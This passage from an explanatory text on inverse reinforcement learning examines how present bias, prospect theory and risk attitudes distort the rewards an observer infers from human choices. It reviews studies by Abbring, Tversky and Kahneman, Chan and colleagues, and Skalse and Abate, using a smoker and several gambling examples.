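Preference reversals are better evidence of present bias, and Abbring and colleagues suggest building the estimation around them. For the smoker, the useful observation is a binding choice made today about tomorrow's cigarette, because a single refusal favours hyperbolic discounting over a liking for smoking by about 14 to 1.

This comparison depends on its own exclusion restriction, which is that a cigarette gives the same pleasure and does the same harm whether the smoker chose it on the spot or the day before. Without it, the observer could attribute the refusal to a difference in taste, as with the cigarettes chosen at home and at the clinic. Abbring and colleagues make the same point about Thaler's example, in which people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Tastes that change over time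 could produce those answers without any reversal. The restriction seems reasonable for apples and cigarettes, at least over a few days.

Suppose the observer knows that the smoker discounts hyperbolically but doesn't know the discount rate, $k$. The smoker chooses to smoke 94 per cent of the time when deciding about today and 12 per cent when deciding about tomorrow. Two frequencies can't determine three unknowns (the pleasure, the harm and $k$), so many combinations fit both frequencies perfectly.

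| $k$ | Pleasure | Harm | Net value without discounting | Chooses to smoke, deciding two days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.75 | −14.2 | −6.4 | 3% |
| 1 | 4 | −10 | −6.0 | 6.5% |
| 2 | 2.56 | −9.5 | −6.9 | 10% |

Smoking has a net value of about −6 or lower in every row and for every other positive $k$. The observer can therefore learn that the cigarette does this smoker more harm than good without learning how steeply the smoker discounts. To find $k$ as well, it could look at choices made two days ahead, but it would need about two hundred of them to tell 6.5 per cent from 10 per cent.

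The size of the net value depends more on the shape of the discount curve. Laibson's weights with $\beta=0.5$ and $\delta=1$ fit the same two frequencies with a pleasure of 2.33 and a harm of −3.33, for a net value of only −1. Choices made further ahead would help here too, because this smoker would choose to smoke 12 per cent of the time when choosing for any day after today.

Other kinds of variation can also narrow down the possible rewards and discount factors. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two environments where its actions have sufficiently different consequences determines the reward up to a constant. This proof assumes that the observer already knows how the agent discounts. Rawat and Rust also cite a result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons reveals both their rewards and their discount factors.

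### Why a naive smoker won't pay for a lock

Unlike a choice about tomorrow, an offer to lock away tomorrow's cigarettes also depends on what the smoker expects to do if the cigarettes stay within reach. The sophisticated smoker, who expects to give in, values the lock at about 0.47. A naive smoker dislikes the prospect of smoking tomorrow just as much, but puts the chance of it at 0.12, as a random slip, and so values the lock at only 0.06.

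The table gives the probability of choosing the first option in each pair, at $\beta=4$.

| Offer made the evening before | Naive smoker | Sophisticated smoker |
|---|---|---|
| No cigarette tomorrow, or a cigarette tomorrow | 88% | 88% |
| A free lock, or leaving the choice open | 56% | 87% |
| A lock for a fee of 0.2, or leaving the choice open | 36% | 74% |

Someone who simply likes smoking would take the first option in any of these pairs less than one time in ten. Regular payment is therefore good evidence that a smoker is time-inconsistent and aware of it. Refusing to pay is much weaker evidence of a taste for smoking, because a naive smoker usually refuses too. To detect the bias in both kinds of smoker, an observer should offer the binding choice, where expectations about later behaviour make no difference.

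When Abbring and colleagues wrote, they knew of no one who had formally used people's willingness to restrict their own choices to estimate discount factors in these models. This approach might not have helped with the mammograms. If Fang and Wang are right that the women were almost completely naive about their present bias, few of them would have paid to commit themselves to the next appointment, even though that bias was one reason they kept missing it.

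## How prospect theory distorts an inferred reward

Quitting smoking requires a definite sacrifice and makes serious illness less likely without ruling it out. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) call this kind of protection probabilistic insurance in *Prospect Theory*, and they found that people dislike it. They asked 95 Stanford students to imagine an insurance policy that was barely worth its price. An alternative policy cost half as much up front. After a fire or theft, chance decided whether the student paid the other half and got full cover, or got the money back and bore the loss. Eighty per cent rejected the alternative, although people should prefer it to the full policy if they weight outcomes by their probabilities and value each extra pound a little less than the last.

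A smoker's choices depend on how the smoker weighs risks as well as delays. Standard IRL multiplies each reward by its probability, which assumes that people are neutral about risk. It can therefore infer the wrong reward even when it models the smoker's discounting correctly.

### How people weigh gains, losses and chances

For a risk-neutral agent, a chance $p$ of a reward $x$ is worth $px$. In prospect theory it is worth $w(p)\,v(x)$, where $v$ is the value function and $w(p)$ is the decision weight. The value function measures $x$ as a gain or loss from a reference point, often what the person has now. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted these formulas for sums of money:

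$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & x < 0 \end{cases} \qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{0.61}}{\left(p^{0.61} + (1-p)^{0.61}\right)^{1/0.61}}$$

The exponent of 0.88 makes each further dollar matter slightly less than the one before, and the factor of 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain. The weighting function overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. A probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.055, while 0.5 gets 0.42 and 0.95 gets 0.79. For losses, the function uses 0.69 instead of 0.61, which makes the distortion milder. When a gamble has several possible gains, the weight of each is $w$ applied to the probability of doing at least that well, minus $w$ applied to the probability of doing better.

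The numbers are medians from 25 graduate students who chose between gambles and sure sums in three sessions. Together the two functions predict that people avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern. Their individual answers were much less regular, with an average correlation of only 0.55 between answers to the same gambles in successive sessions. An observer would therefore need many choices to estimate one person's curve.

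### A raffle for a guitar

Suppose a raffle ticket gives a 1 per cent chance of winning a guitar that a person values at 100 dollars. The person regularly chooses the ticket over 2 dollars in cash. Prospect theory predicts this choice, because the ticket has a value of $0.055 \times 100^{0.88} = 3.2$ and the cash has a value of $2^{0.88} = 1.8$.

A risk-neutral observer who takes dollars at face value but doesn't know what the guitar is worth must conclude that 1 per cent of its value exceeds 2 dollars, so the guitar is worth more than 200 dollars. Suppose an assistant with this inferred reward has to choose, on the person's behalf, between 80 dollars and a coin toss for the guitar. It takes the coin toss, which it values at over 100 dollars. The person values the toss at about 37 dollars and would prefer the 80.

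Tversky and Kahneman recommend their formula for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and they warn that people may greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them. In their data, the median student valued a 1 per cent chance of 200 dollars at 10 dollars, which is five times its average payout and more than the formula predicts.

The observer's mistake changes with the odds. The table shows the median answers that Tversky and Kahneman recorded for a $100 prize, and the prize size that a risk-neutral observer would infer from each answer if it didn't know the real one.

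| Chance of winning | Equally good sum in cash | Inferred worth of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 280 |
| 25% | 25 | 100 |
| 50% | 36 | 72 |
| 75% | 52 | 69 |
| 95% | 78 | 82 |

The same thing can happen with the smoker's view of an illness. Suppose quitting would lower the chance of the illness from 50 to 25 per cent, and a new treatment could then remove the remaining risk. Each removes the same amount of risk, but with the median weights for losses, quitting lowers the decision weight by 0.16 and the treatment lowers it by 0.29. The observer infers that the illness is only 64 per cent as bad as the smoker thinks if it looks at what the smoker would give up to quit, and 117 per cent as bad if it looks at what the smoker would give up for the treatment.

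### What a reward function can absorb

The curved value function does not make predictions less accurate if the person applies it to each reward separately. Someone who discounts exponentially and maximises the expected sum of $\gamma^t v(R_t)$ behaves exactly like an unbiased agent whose reward is $v(R)$. Standard IRL therefore infers $v(R)$, subject to the usual ambiguities, and correctly models how the person acts. However, the observer then treats any bias in $v$ as part of what the person wants.

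To measure loss aversion, Tversky and Kahneman asked how large a gain would make people accept an even chance of losing 100 dollars, and the median answer was 202 dollars. The observer concludes that losing 100 dollars is as bad as winning 202 is good. An assistant with this reward would turn down each of a hundred separate offers of a coin toss that wins 150 dollars or loses 100. Together, the tosses would win 2,500 dollars on average, with less than a 2 per cent chance of losing money overall.

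An observer whose model included the published formula would also get this case wrong. With the median parameters, the formula predicts a required gain of $274, but people asked for $202.

A strange enough reward function can also explain all five answers in the table above. If 100 dollars is worth 1, the function only has to assign 0.05 to 14 dollars, 0.25 to 25 dollars, 0.5 to 36 dollars, 0.75 to 52 dollars and 0.95 to 78 dollars. This S-shaped value of money is implausible, but the choices don't contradict it. To show that a reward function can't always account for probability weighting, we need choices that contradict each other whatever the outcomes are worth.

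### Two choices that no reward fits

Kahneman and Tversky found such a pair by adapting an example from the economist Maurice Allais. They gave 95 people two hypothetical choices. The prizes were in Israeli pounds, and a typical family's net income was then about 3,000 pounds a month.

| Safer option | Share choosing it | Riskier option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 80% | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% |
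| 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% |

The lower row is the upper row with every chance of winning divided by four. Let $u$ be the reward for each sum, with zero for winning nothing. Preferring the certain 3,000 means $u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000)$. Preferring the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 means $0.2\,u(4000) > 0.25\,u(3000)$, or $u(3000) < 0.8\,u(4000)$. No reward function satisfies both inequalities, and more than half of the respondents broke the rule.

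Decision weights explain the switch. Going from certainty to an 80 per cent chance multiplies the weight by 0.61, but going from 25 to 20 per cent multiplies it by 0.90. The larger prize is worth 1.29 times as much as the smaller one, which is enough to make up for the second reduction but not the first.

Allowing for random error doesn't let the standard observer explain these choices. Suppose a single person made them with the frequencies in the table. Under softmax, the log odds are proportional to the difference in value, which has the same sign in both rows but is a quarter as large in the lower one. Someone who takes the certain 3,000 80 per cent of the time should therefore choose the 25 per cent chance of 3,000 about 59 per cent of the time, but the table shows 35 per cent. Even the best fit to both rows together wrongly predicts that the person will choose this option more often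 than the alternative.

### When the reference point moves

Prospect theory also allows a person's choice to change when the possible final outcomes stay the same. Someone with nothing takes 3,000 for certain over an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Suppose the same person is first given 4,000, then has to choose between handing back 1,000 and accepting a 20 per cent chance of losing all 4,000. The final sums and their probabilities are the same. But if the person treats the 4,000 as the reference point, the median parameters make the gamble about 13 per cent less unpleasant than the certain loss, so the person gambles.

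People gamble to avoid losses. When Kahneman and Tversky changed the gains in one of their problems to losses, 92 per cent of respondents preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000.

An observer cannot fit both choices if its states include only how much money the person ends up with. Adding the reference point to the state solves this in principle, because the reward for having 3,000 can then depend on whether the person gained it or was left with it out of 4,000. But the observer has to guess the reference point, which could be what the person has, used to have, or recently came to expect. A record of actions doesn't directly show any of these.

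### Caution that looks like patience

An observer who misjudges a person's attitude to risk may also misjudge how that person discounts future rewards. Moghimi and colleagues describe an agent on a grid with six destinations, each with its own delay and gamble. One gives a reward of 70 or nothing, with equal chances, after three steps, and another gives 70 or 20 after nine. They combined three levels of risk aversion with two kinds of discounting, and each of the six combinations led to a different destination.

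A moderately risk-averse agent that discounts hyperbolically, with $k=1$, heads for the reward nine steps away. An observer who knows the payoffs but assumes risk neutrality and exponential discounting can explain that choice only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.96. This would give a reward nine steps away more than two thirds of its full weight, whereas the agent gives it one tenth. The observer therefore infers that the agent is patient, when the agent chose the distant reward because it dislikes ending up with nothing.

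### Inferring the value function

Several research groups have tried to infer people's attitudes to risk instead of assuming neutrality. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, tell the observer the rewards and let it infer the shape of the value function. Their agent compares what an action brings, including the discounted value of the next state, with the value it has already given that action. A surplus counts as a gain and a shortfall as a loss. The action's value is the number at which the two balance:

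$$\mathbb{E}\Big[v\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)\Big] = 0.$$

Suppose an agent's value function is linear except that shortfalls count double. The agent values an even chance of 10 or nothing at 3.33 instead of 5, because the gamble's value to it, $Q$, satisfies $0.5\,(10 - Q) = 0.5 \times 2Q$. The observer fits the value function's parameters to the recorded actions iteratively, much as the maximum causal entropy method fits its weights.

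This model can reproduce the conflicting pair of choices without a weighting function. The agent that counts shortfalls double values an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 at 2,667, so it takes the certain 3,000. It values a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 at 444 and a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 at 429, so in that choice it takes the larger prize. But it values the raffle ticket at only 50 cents. If gains and losses have the same exponent, the model can fit all three choices only with an exponent above about 1.2, whereas Tversky and Kahneman measured 0.88. An exponent inferred by the algorithm is therefore not an estimate of theirs, even though the formula for $v$ looks the same.

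Ratliff and Mazumdar tested the method on a gridworld where each move had a 7 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction. With 1,000 recorded walks and the right family of curves, the inferred policy misplaced an average of 1 to 5 per cent of the probability of each action for agents with prospect-theory curves. They then fitted an exponential curve, which bends the same way everywhere, to an agent that avoids risk for gains and seeks it for losses. The error rose from 1.5 to 5.4 per cent, but the fitted agent's most likely route still matched the real agent's. A match between routes is therefore poor evidence that the observer has correctly inferred someone's attitude to risk.

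In a second test, simulated passengers decided whether to take a ride or wait for the price to change. Prices and travel times came from Uber's data for one journey in Washington. The observer knew the passengers' rewards, and the errors were about 1 per cent. Neither test shows that the method can separate a real person's loss aversion from what the person wants.

### Drivers who prepare for the worst

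In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) inferred people's rewards and risk attitudes together. Their behavioural model uses coherent risk measures from finance. The agent considers a set of possible probabilities and judges each action by its average reward under whichever probabilities in the set make that average lowest. The agent is risk-neutral if the set contains only the true probabilities, and plans for the worst outcome if the set contains all possible probabilities.

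Such a set can also represent a dislike of unknown odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single estimate of the unknown mixture can explain both preferences, but an agent that assumes the worst mixture for each bet would have them.

Ten volunteers sat in a driving simulator and followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car ahead carried on (probability 0.3), sped up (0.3), braked (0.3) or changed lanes (0.1). The volunteers knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities. Singh and colleagues fitted their model and a risk-neutral one to a minute of driving, then used each to predict the next minute. Their model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten people, by 2.6 to 22 per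 cent.

The largest gain was for a driver who stayed about six car lengths behind. The model fit this behavior with a set in which the chance of braking ran from about 0.5 to 0.85. Suppose braking carries a penalty of 10 for a close follower, and hanging back carries a penalty of 4. The average penalty for following closely is 3 at the true probability of 0.3 but 8.5 at the top of the set, so the driver hangs back. An observer who assumed the driver was risk-neutral would have to infer a braking penalty of more than 13.

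Something similar happened with another driver. Singh and colleagues report the weight each model gave to each of the driver's aims, with the weights adding up to 1. Their own model gave 0.64 to not falling behind and 0.07 to not getting too close, while the risk-neutral model gave 0.23 and 0.19. The risk-neutral model appears to have represented caution about the other car as a lack of interest in keeping up. For the driver who stayed six lengths behind, the two models inferred nearly the same weights, but the risk-neutral one made worse predictions.

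Nobody knows these drivers' true weights, so the comparison shows that the choice of model changes the inferred reward, but not which reward is right. The drivers also had only a minute to learn how often the other car braked, so an inferred range of 0.5 to 0.85 might reflect a dislike of risk or a wrong estimate of how often it braked.

Coherent risk measures leave out a good part of prospect theory. If the set of probability distributions includes the true one, the agent never values a gamble above its average, so it would not prefer the raffle ticket to 2 dollars, or prefer a gamble to a certain loss equal to the gamble's average loss. This may matter little when modeling a person who is following an erratic driver, but a great deal when modeling people in a betting shop.

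Learning the set can take many demonstrations, because each observed choice rules out only some probabilities and similar situations tend to rule out the same ones. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) let the learner influence which situation comes next, favouring those likely to rule out further probabilities. The estimates settled faster and varied less. Choosing what to ask can therefore help an observer of risky choices, just as asking about tomorrow's cigarette helps an observer of the smoker.

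### People who keep count of their winnings

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, apply the utility curve to the sum of an agent's rewards instead of to each reward. The agent maximises the expected utility of that total, so its choices depend on what it has already won. Someone might take 50 euros over a gamble for 150 when they have won nothing so far, but gamble when they already have 1,000.

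An ordinary policy depends only on the current state, so it can't represent choices that change with past winnings. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 people from their laboratory what they would do at each point of a five-step problem, given different winnings so far. Ten of them chose different actions depending on their winnings. Adding the running total to the state lets a policy represent these choices. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so Lazzati and Metelli round the totals to a grid.

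Lazzati and Metelli assume that the observer knows the reward and has to learn only the utility. Even then, one environment is seldom enough. If someone takes 50 euros over an even chance of 100, the observer learns that 50 has at least half the utility of 100, but not whether the person would also have taken 40. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities can both fit all of a person's behaviour in one environment, yet have no optimal policy in common once the probabilities change. If an environment involves no chance, the utility doesn't affect behaviour, so the observer learns nothing about it. An observer who could see the person's optimal behaviour under every possible combination of rewards and probabilities could determine the utility exactly.

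Their agent weights utilities by the true probabilities, so the pair of choices from 1979 contradicts this model too. They leave for later work the problem of inferring the reward and the utility together, which they call the most interesting and challenging version.

### Using prospect theory without undoing a bias

A robot that works beside someone may only need to predict what the person will do next, which it can do without deciding whether a cautious choice is a mistake. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) gave robots a prospect-theory model of their human partners. In user studies on driving and cup stacking, this model predicted risky choices better than a softmax model did, and the better predictions made the collaboration safer and more efficient.

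*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which uses prospect theory to train language models. People mark single answers as good or bad, and training makes good answers more probable and bad ones less so. The training loss passes each change in probability through an S-shaped curve around a reference point, with separate weights for good and bad answers. The curve resembles prospect theory's value function, but the method has no counterpart to probability weighting. It uses the marks as given and doesn't try to infer what people would have said without their biases, so it doesn't make the kind of correction that IRL needs.

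### Which attitudes to risk are errors?

An observer that models risk attitudes correctly still has to decide which of them to pass on to an assistant. The easiest to defend is risk aversion that comes from the diminishing utility of wealth. If a second thousand dollars would improve someone's life less than the first, refusing to risk the first for an even chance of winning the second is sensible and consistent with expected utility theory.

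This can't explain caution about small sums, however. Suppose that, however much money someone had, they would only just accept an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 202. If declining utility of wealth were the whole reason, the value they place on an extra dollar would fall by at least half each time they became 302 dollars richer. If they were 3,020 dollars richer, they would value it less than a thousandth as much. Singh and colleagues cite a general theorem of this kind by the economist Matthew Rabin. So the person either finds losses painful in themselves, which an assistant might reasonably respect, or looks at each gamble in isolation and would accept a hundred of them after seeing the combined odds.

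Probability weighting looks more like a mistake, because a ticket with a 1 per cent chance wins one time in a hundred however the buyer feels about it. It can also lead people to pay fees that gain them nothing. Suppose someone has a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and, like the majority, would rather have a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. They pay a small fee to exchange tickets. The new ticket works in two stages, with a 25 per cent chance of reaching the second stage and then an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. If they reach the second stage, they prefer 3,000 for certain and pay another fee to change back. They end up with the 3,000 that the original ticket would have given them, minus two fees.

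Kahneman and Tversky found that people tend to ignore what their options have in common. Someone who noticed the two stages might therefore ignore the first stage and refuse the first exchange. They would avoid the fees, but their choice would then depend on how the seller described the ticket, which is hard to defend as a preference about money.

A defender can reply that the outcomes are not the same. A raffle ticket may bring a week of pleasant daydreams, which are worth something even if the ticket loses. Winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed 3,000 may hurt more than losing a bet that was unlikely to pay off. If so, the reward should include these feelings, and the choices break no rule.

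Tversky and Kahneman have some evidence against one version of this reply. They asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first pair, 68 per cent took a sure 25,000 dollars over a bet that paid 25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and 75,000 if it was above 35. The second pair was the same except that neither option paid anything below 30 points, and 77 per cent now chose the option that could pay 75,000. Within each pair, both options paid the same amount below 30 points, so nobody could regret their choice there, and the possible regrets elsewhere were identical in the two pairs. Regret at having picked the wrong option therefore can't explain the switch. Disappointment at getting less than expected could still explain it, because only the first pair offered a sure gain.

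Whether an assistant should choose 3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 on someone's behalf depends on how the observer explains that person's past choices. If the person overweights certainty by mistake, cares only about the money and values each extra unit almost equally, the assistant should take the gamble, which pays 3,200 on average. If losing the gamble would leave the person miserable for a month, the assistant should take the 3,000. Either person could have made exactly the same choices so far.

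## How large the error is when the assumed model is wrong

An observer with the wrong behavioural model can infer that the smoker likes smoking, all things considered. But one invented smoker can't show how often such mistakes happen or how large they usually are. In experiments on real people, nobody can check what the observer inferred, because nobody knows a real person's reward function. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated biased people and chose the reward functions themselves.

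### Simulated people with known rewards

The usual way to compute an optimal policy is the Bellman update. It starts with a guess at the value $V$ of every state and repeatedly replaces it with

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

until the numbers stop changing. Chan and colleagues created biased agents by altering one part of this formula at a time.

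| Part altered | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Softmax choice |
| The probabilities | Optimism, pessimism, or an exaggerated sense of control |
| The reward | Loss aversion and a weaker response to large amounts ("prospect bias") |
| The sum of present and future reward | Caring only about the most intense moment |
| The discounting | A lower $\gamma$, foresight of only a few steps, or hyperbolic discounting |

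These agents acted in 20 randomly generated MDPs, each with ten states and two actions. An agent earned a reward for leaving any of three particular states, and each of the three rewards could take four values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The observer saw up to 30 steps of behaviour and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so its mistakes could not come from approximation.

Chan and colleagues scored the observer by its log loss, which is $-\ln p$ when the observer gives the true reward a probability of $p$. An observer that ignores the behaviour and keeps its uniform prior over the 64 candidate rewards has a log loss of $\ln 64$, about 4.16. When the observer assumed softmax rationality with $\beta=10$ and the agent had a different bias, its log loss could be higher than this. The increase in log loss from using the wrong model was also much larger than the differences between correctly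 modelled biases.

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so an observer that is usually right can still have a high average loss. Suppose an observer gives the true reward a probability of 0.9 in nine cases out of ten, and a probability of $10^{-20}$ in the tenth. Its average log loss is 4.7, which is worse than knowing nothing. Overconfidence of this size is realistic, since after 100 days the standard observer's evidence that the smoker likes smoking was already stronger than $10^{20}$ to 1.

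In a small gridworld, an agent that looks only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for it to consider. The softmax model assumes that the agent considered both, so it infers that the nearby reward isn't much smaller than the distant one.

Chan and colleagues also tested observers that were given the type of bias but not its strength. In many cases these observers did much better than the observer that assumed softmax. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a low $\gamma$ and a short planning horizon, was better than ignoring short-sightedness.

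The smoker example shows the same pattern. Suppose the observer knows that a cigarette's pleasure is worth 4 and that the smoker values smoking 0.67 above abstaining at the moment of choice. With the true $k$ of 1, the observer infers a harm of −10 and a net value of −6. Assuming a $k$ of 0.5 gives a net value of −2.7, and assuming a $k$ of 2 gives −12.7. These errors are large, but any observer who assumes a $k$ above 0.1 still correctly concludes that the cigarette does more harm than good. An observer who leaves out discounting infers a net value of +0.67 and so concludes the opposite.

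### When a bias reveals more than rational behaviour

Chan and colleagues expected biased people to be harder to learn from than rational ones, even for an observer with the right model. They found the opposite. With 30 steps of behaviour, every type of bias except prospect bias had some strength at which the observer inferred the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational agent. (They picked the best strength for each type, so this doesn't mean that biases help on average.)

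The clearest example is a simulated driver who wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars. The four candidate rewards differ only in how much the driver cares about keeping up speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the cars under all four rewards, so the observer learns practically nothing. Its log loss is 1.383, compared with $\ln 4$, or 1.386, for guessing among the four. A driver who plans only three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if speed matters enough to them. The log loss is then 0.690, which corresponds to giving the true reward a probability of about one half. We would expect this if two of the rewards lead to overtaking and two to merging. At a horizon of five steps the log loss is 0.824, which fits one reward leading to different behaviour from the other three.

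A second inference method, which returns a single best estimate, gave similar results. The inferred weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the true ones at a horizon of three, with a cosine similarity of 0.999. The similarity fell to 0.35 at a horizon of seven, even though Chan and colleagues had started the search from the true weights.

Known hyperbolic discounting can help in the same way. An observer who knows an exponential discounter's $\gamma$ learns nothing new about the rewards from choices about tomorrow's cigarette. For a hyperbolic discounter with a known $k$ of 1, the two kinds of choice give two different equations,

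$$\text{pleasure} - \frac{\text{harm}}{3} = 0.67 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\text{pleasure}}{2} - \frac{\text{harm}}{4} = -0.5,$$

and together they have only one solution, a pleasure of 4 and a harm of 10. The preference reversal that misleads the standard observer lets a better-informed one separate the pleasure from the harm.

Chan and colleagues also prove that the advantage can be arbitrarily large. Suppose one action brings a reward of $n$, an unknown whole number, and the other brings nothing. A rational agent always takes the first action and so reveals nothing about $n$, while a softmax agent takes it with a probability that differs for every $n$. The proof assumes the observer knows these probabilities exactly. At $\beta=1$, an agent with $n=5$ takes the first action 99.3 per cent of the time and one with $n=6$ takes it 99.8 per cent of the time, so in practice the observer would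 need a long record of an agent's choices to tell which value of $n$ it has.

They suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. But they also say that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model of it, and when Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data, they gained very little over assuming softmax.

### How the simulated biases differ from the real ones

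The prospect agent uses only a simplified form of prospect theory's value function. It replaces a gain $r$ by $\ln(1+r)$ and a loss of the same size by $-c\ln(1+r)$, where $c$ sets the degree of loss aversion. It weights outcomes by their true probabilities. It would take 2 dollars in cash over a 1 per cent chance of a guitar worth 100 dollars, since $\ln 3$ is about 1.1 and $0.01\ln 101$ is about 0.05. It also could never make the pair of choices between 3,000 and 4,000 pounds that is inconsistent with every reward function.

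Chan and colleagues point out that the agent with prospect bias is an unbiased agent with a different reward. That may be why prospect bias was the exception. The logarithm brings rewards closer together. A reward of 4 is four times as large as a reward of 1, but only 2.3 times as large after the change. Agents with different rewards therefore behave more alike, so the observer has less evidence for telling their rewards apart. The experiment can't show what happens when people overweight small probabilities.

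The hyperbolic agent is further from the people psychologists have studied. Its update, which Chan and colleagues took from a model by William Alexander and Joshua Brown, is

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\frac{R(s,a,s') + V(s')}{1 + kV(s')}.$$

The update's denominator contains the value of the next state where the usual hyperbolic formula has the delay. Applying the update repeatedly to a single reward $x$ that is $t$ steps away gives it a value of $x/(1+ktx)$. This curve is a hyperbola, but its steepness, $kx$, grows with the reward, so the agent is more impatient about large rewards than small ones, which is the opposite of how Thaler's respondents behaved.

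The agent also never reverses a preference. The reciprocal of its value for 100 dollars in $t$ days is $1/100 + kt$, and for 110 dollars a day later it is $1/110 + k(t+1)$. The difference between them doesn't depend on $t$, so the agent makes the same choice a month ahead as on the day. With negative rewards, the update can assign a positive value to a harm. At $k=1$, a harm of −10 one step away has a value of $-10/(1-10)$, or about +1.1.

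The simulations are therefore good evidence about short-sighted agents but rather weak evidence about people like the smoker, who decide today not to smoke tomorrow and then change their minds.

### A wrong noise level does little harm

Simulations also cover only the environments and biases somebody thought to include, while theorems can cover every possible one, usually through a worst-case analysis.

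Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that a softmax observer who makes the common mistake of assuming the wrong $\beta$, but has everything else right, still infers a reward that ranks all policies correctly. An observer who assumes twice the true $\beta$ infers rewards half as large, which leaves the ranking the same.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a general reason why other models share this property. Suppose a behavioural model ignores the scale of the reward, and small changes in the reward never cause sudden jumps in behaviour. Shrinking any reward towards zero would then leave the behaviour unchanged, so every reward would produce the same behaviour as a reward of zero. A useful model without sudden jumps must therefore respond to scale, and an observer can mistake a change of scale for a change in the amount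 of noise.

The result applies only when the person has the same noise level in all states, so it doesn't cover a smoker who is more careless in the evening. The observer must also infer all the rewards from behaviour. If it already knows that the cigarette is worth 3, someone who smokes on 70 evenings in 100 seems to value a rough morning at −2.4 if $\beta=1$ and at −2.9 if $\beta=2$. Smoking is the better choice under both values, but a cigarette that caused a slightly worse morning could be worth smoking under one and not the other.

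A softmax model tolerates much more misspecification if the observer only needs to identify the best policy, not rank all the others. Skalse and Abate show that the person's errors can then take any form, as long as every action has a nonzero probability and the best action is always the most likely. A strict optimality model tolerates no misspecification, whether the observer needs the best policy or the full ranking. But neither result helps with the smoker, whose most likely action is not the best one by their own undiscounted rewards.

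### A slightly wrong discount rate can do unlimited harm

In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate $\gamma$ can't be sure of inferring a reward with exactly the right optimal policies. In 2024, they proved that a nearly correct $\gamma$ doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward either, although they had earlier thought it would probably give one.

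This required a way to measure how far apart two reward functions are. Simply subtracting one from the other doesn't work. A reward and ten times that reward rank all policies the same way but are far apart as lists of numbers, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together and rank every pair of policies in opposite order. Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance, which takes three steps:

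1. Among all the rewards that differ from the given one only by potential shaping and by redistributing reward among an action's outcomes, choose the one with the smallest overall size.
2. Divide it by its size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and halve the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the rewards still have something in common. Skalse and Abate describe such rewards as nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated, but by the formula orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart. A small distance does guarantee a small loss from using the wrong reward. If somebody switches to a policy that is at least as good under one reward, the loss under the other, as a share of the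 gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance.

Their theorem shows that if the assumed discount rate differs at all from the true one, no distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions can be guaranteed. It applies in every environment where actions affect what happens next, and to every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including strict optimality, softmax and maximum causal entropy.

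The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let $\gamma_1$ be the rate the observer assumes and $\gamma_2$ the true one. Whatever reward $R$ the observer infers, it could equally well have inferred $R$ plus potential shaping at $\gamma_1$, because both fit the behaviour. We can split the added terms in two:

$$\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma_2\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s').$$

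The part in square brackets is potential shaping at the true rate, so it does not change the behavior of someone who plans at that rate. The remainder is a bonus or penalty for entering the state $s'$. A large enough potential $\Phi$ makes this remainder larger than everything else in the reward, however close $\gamma_1$ is to $\gamma_2$.

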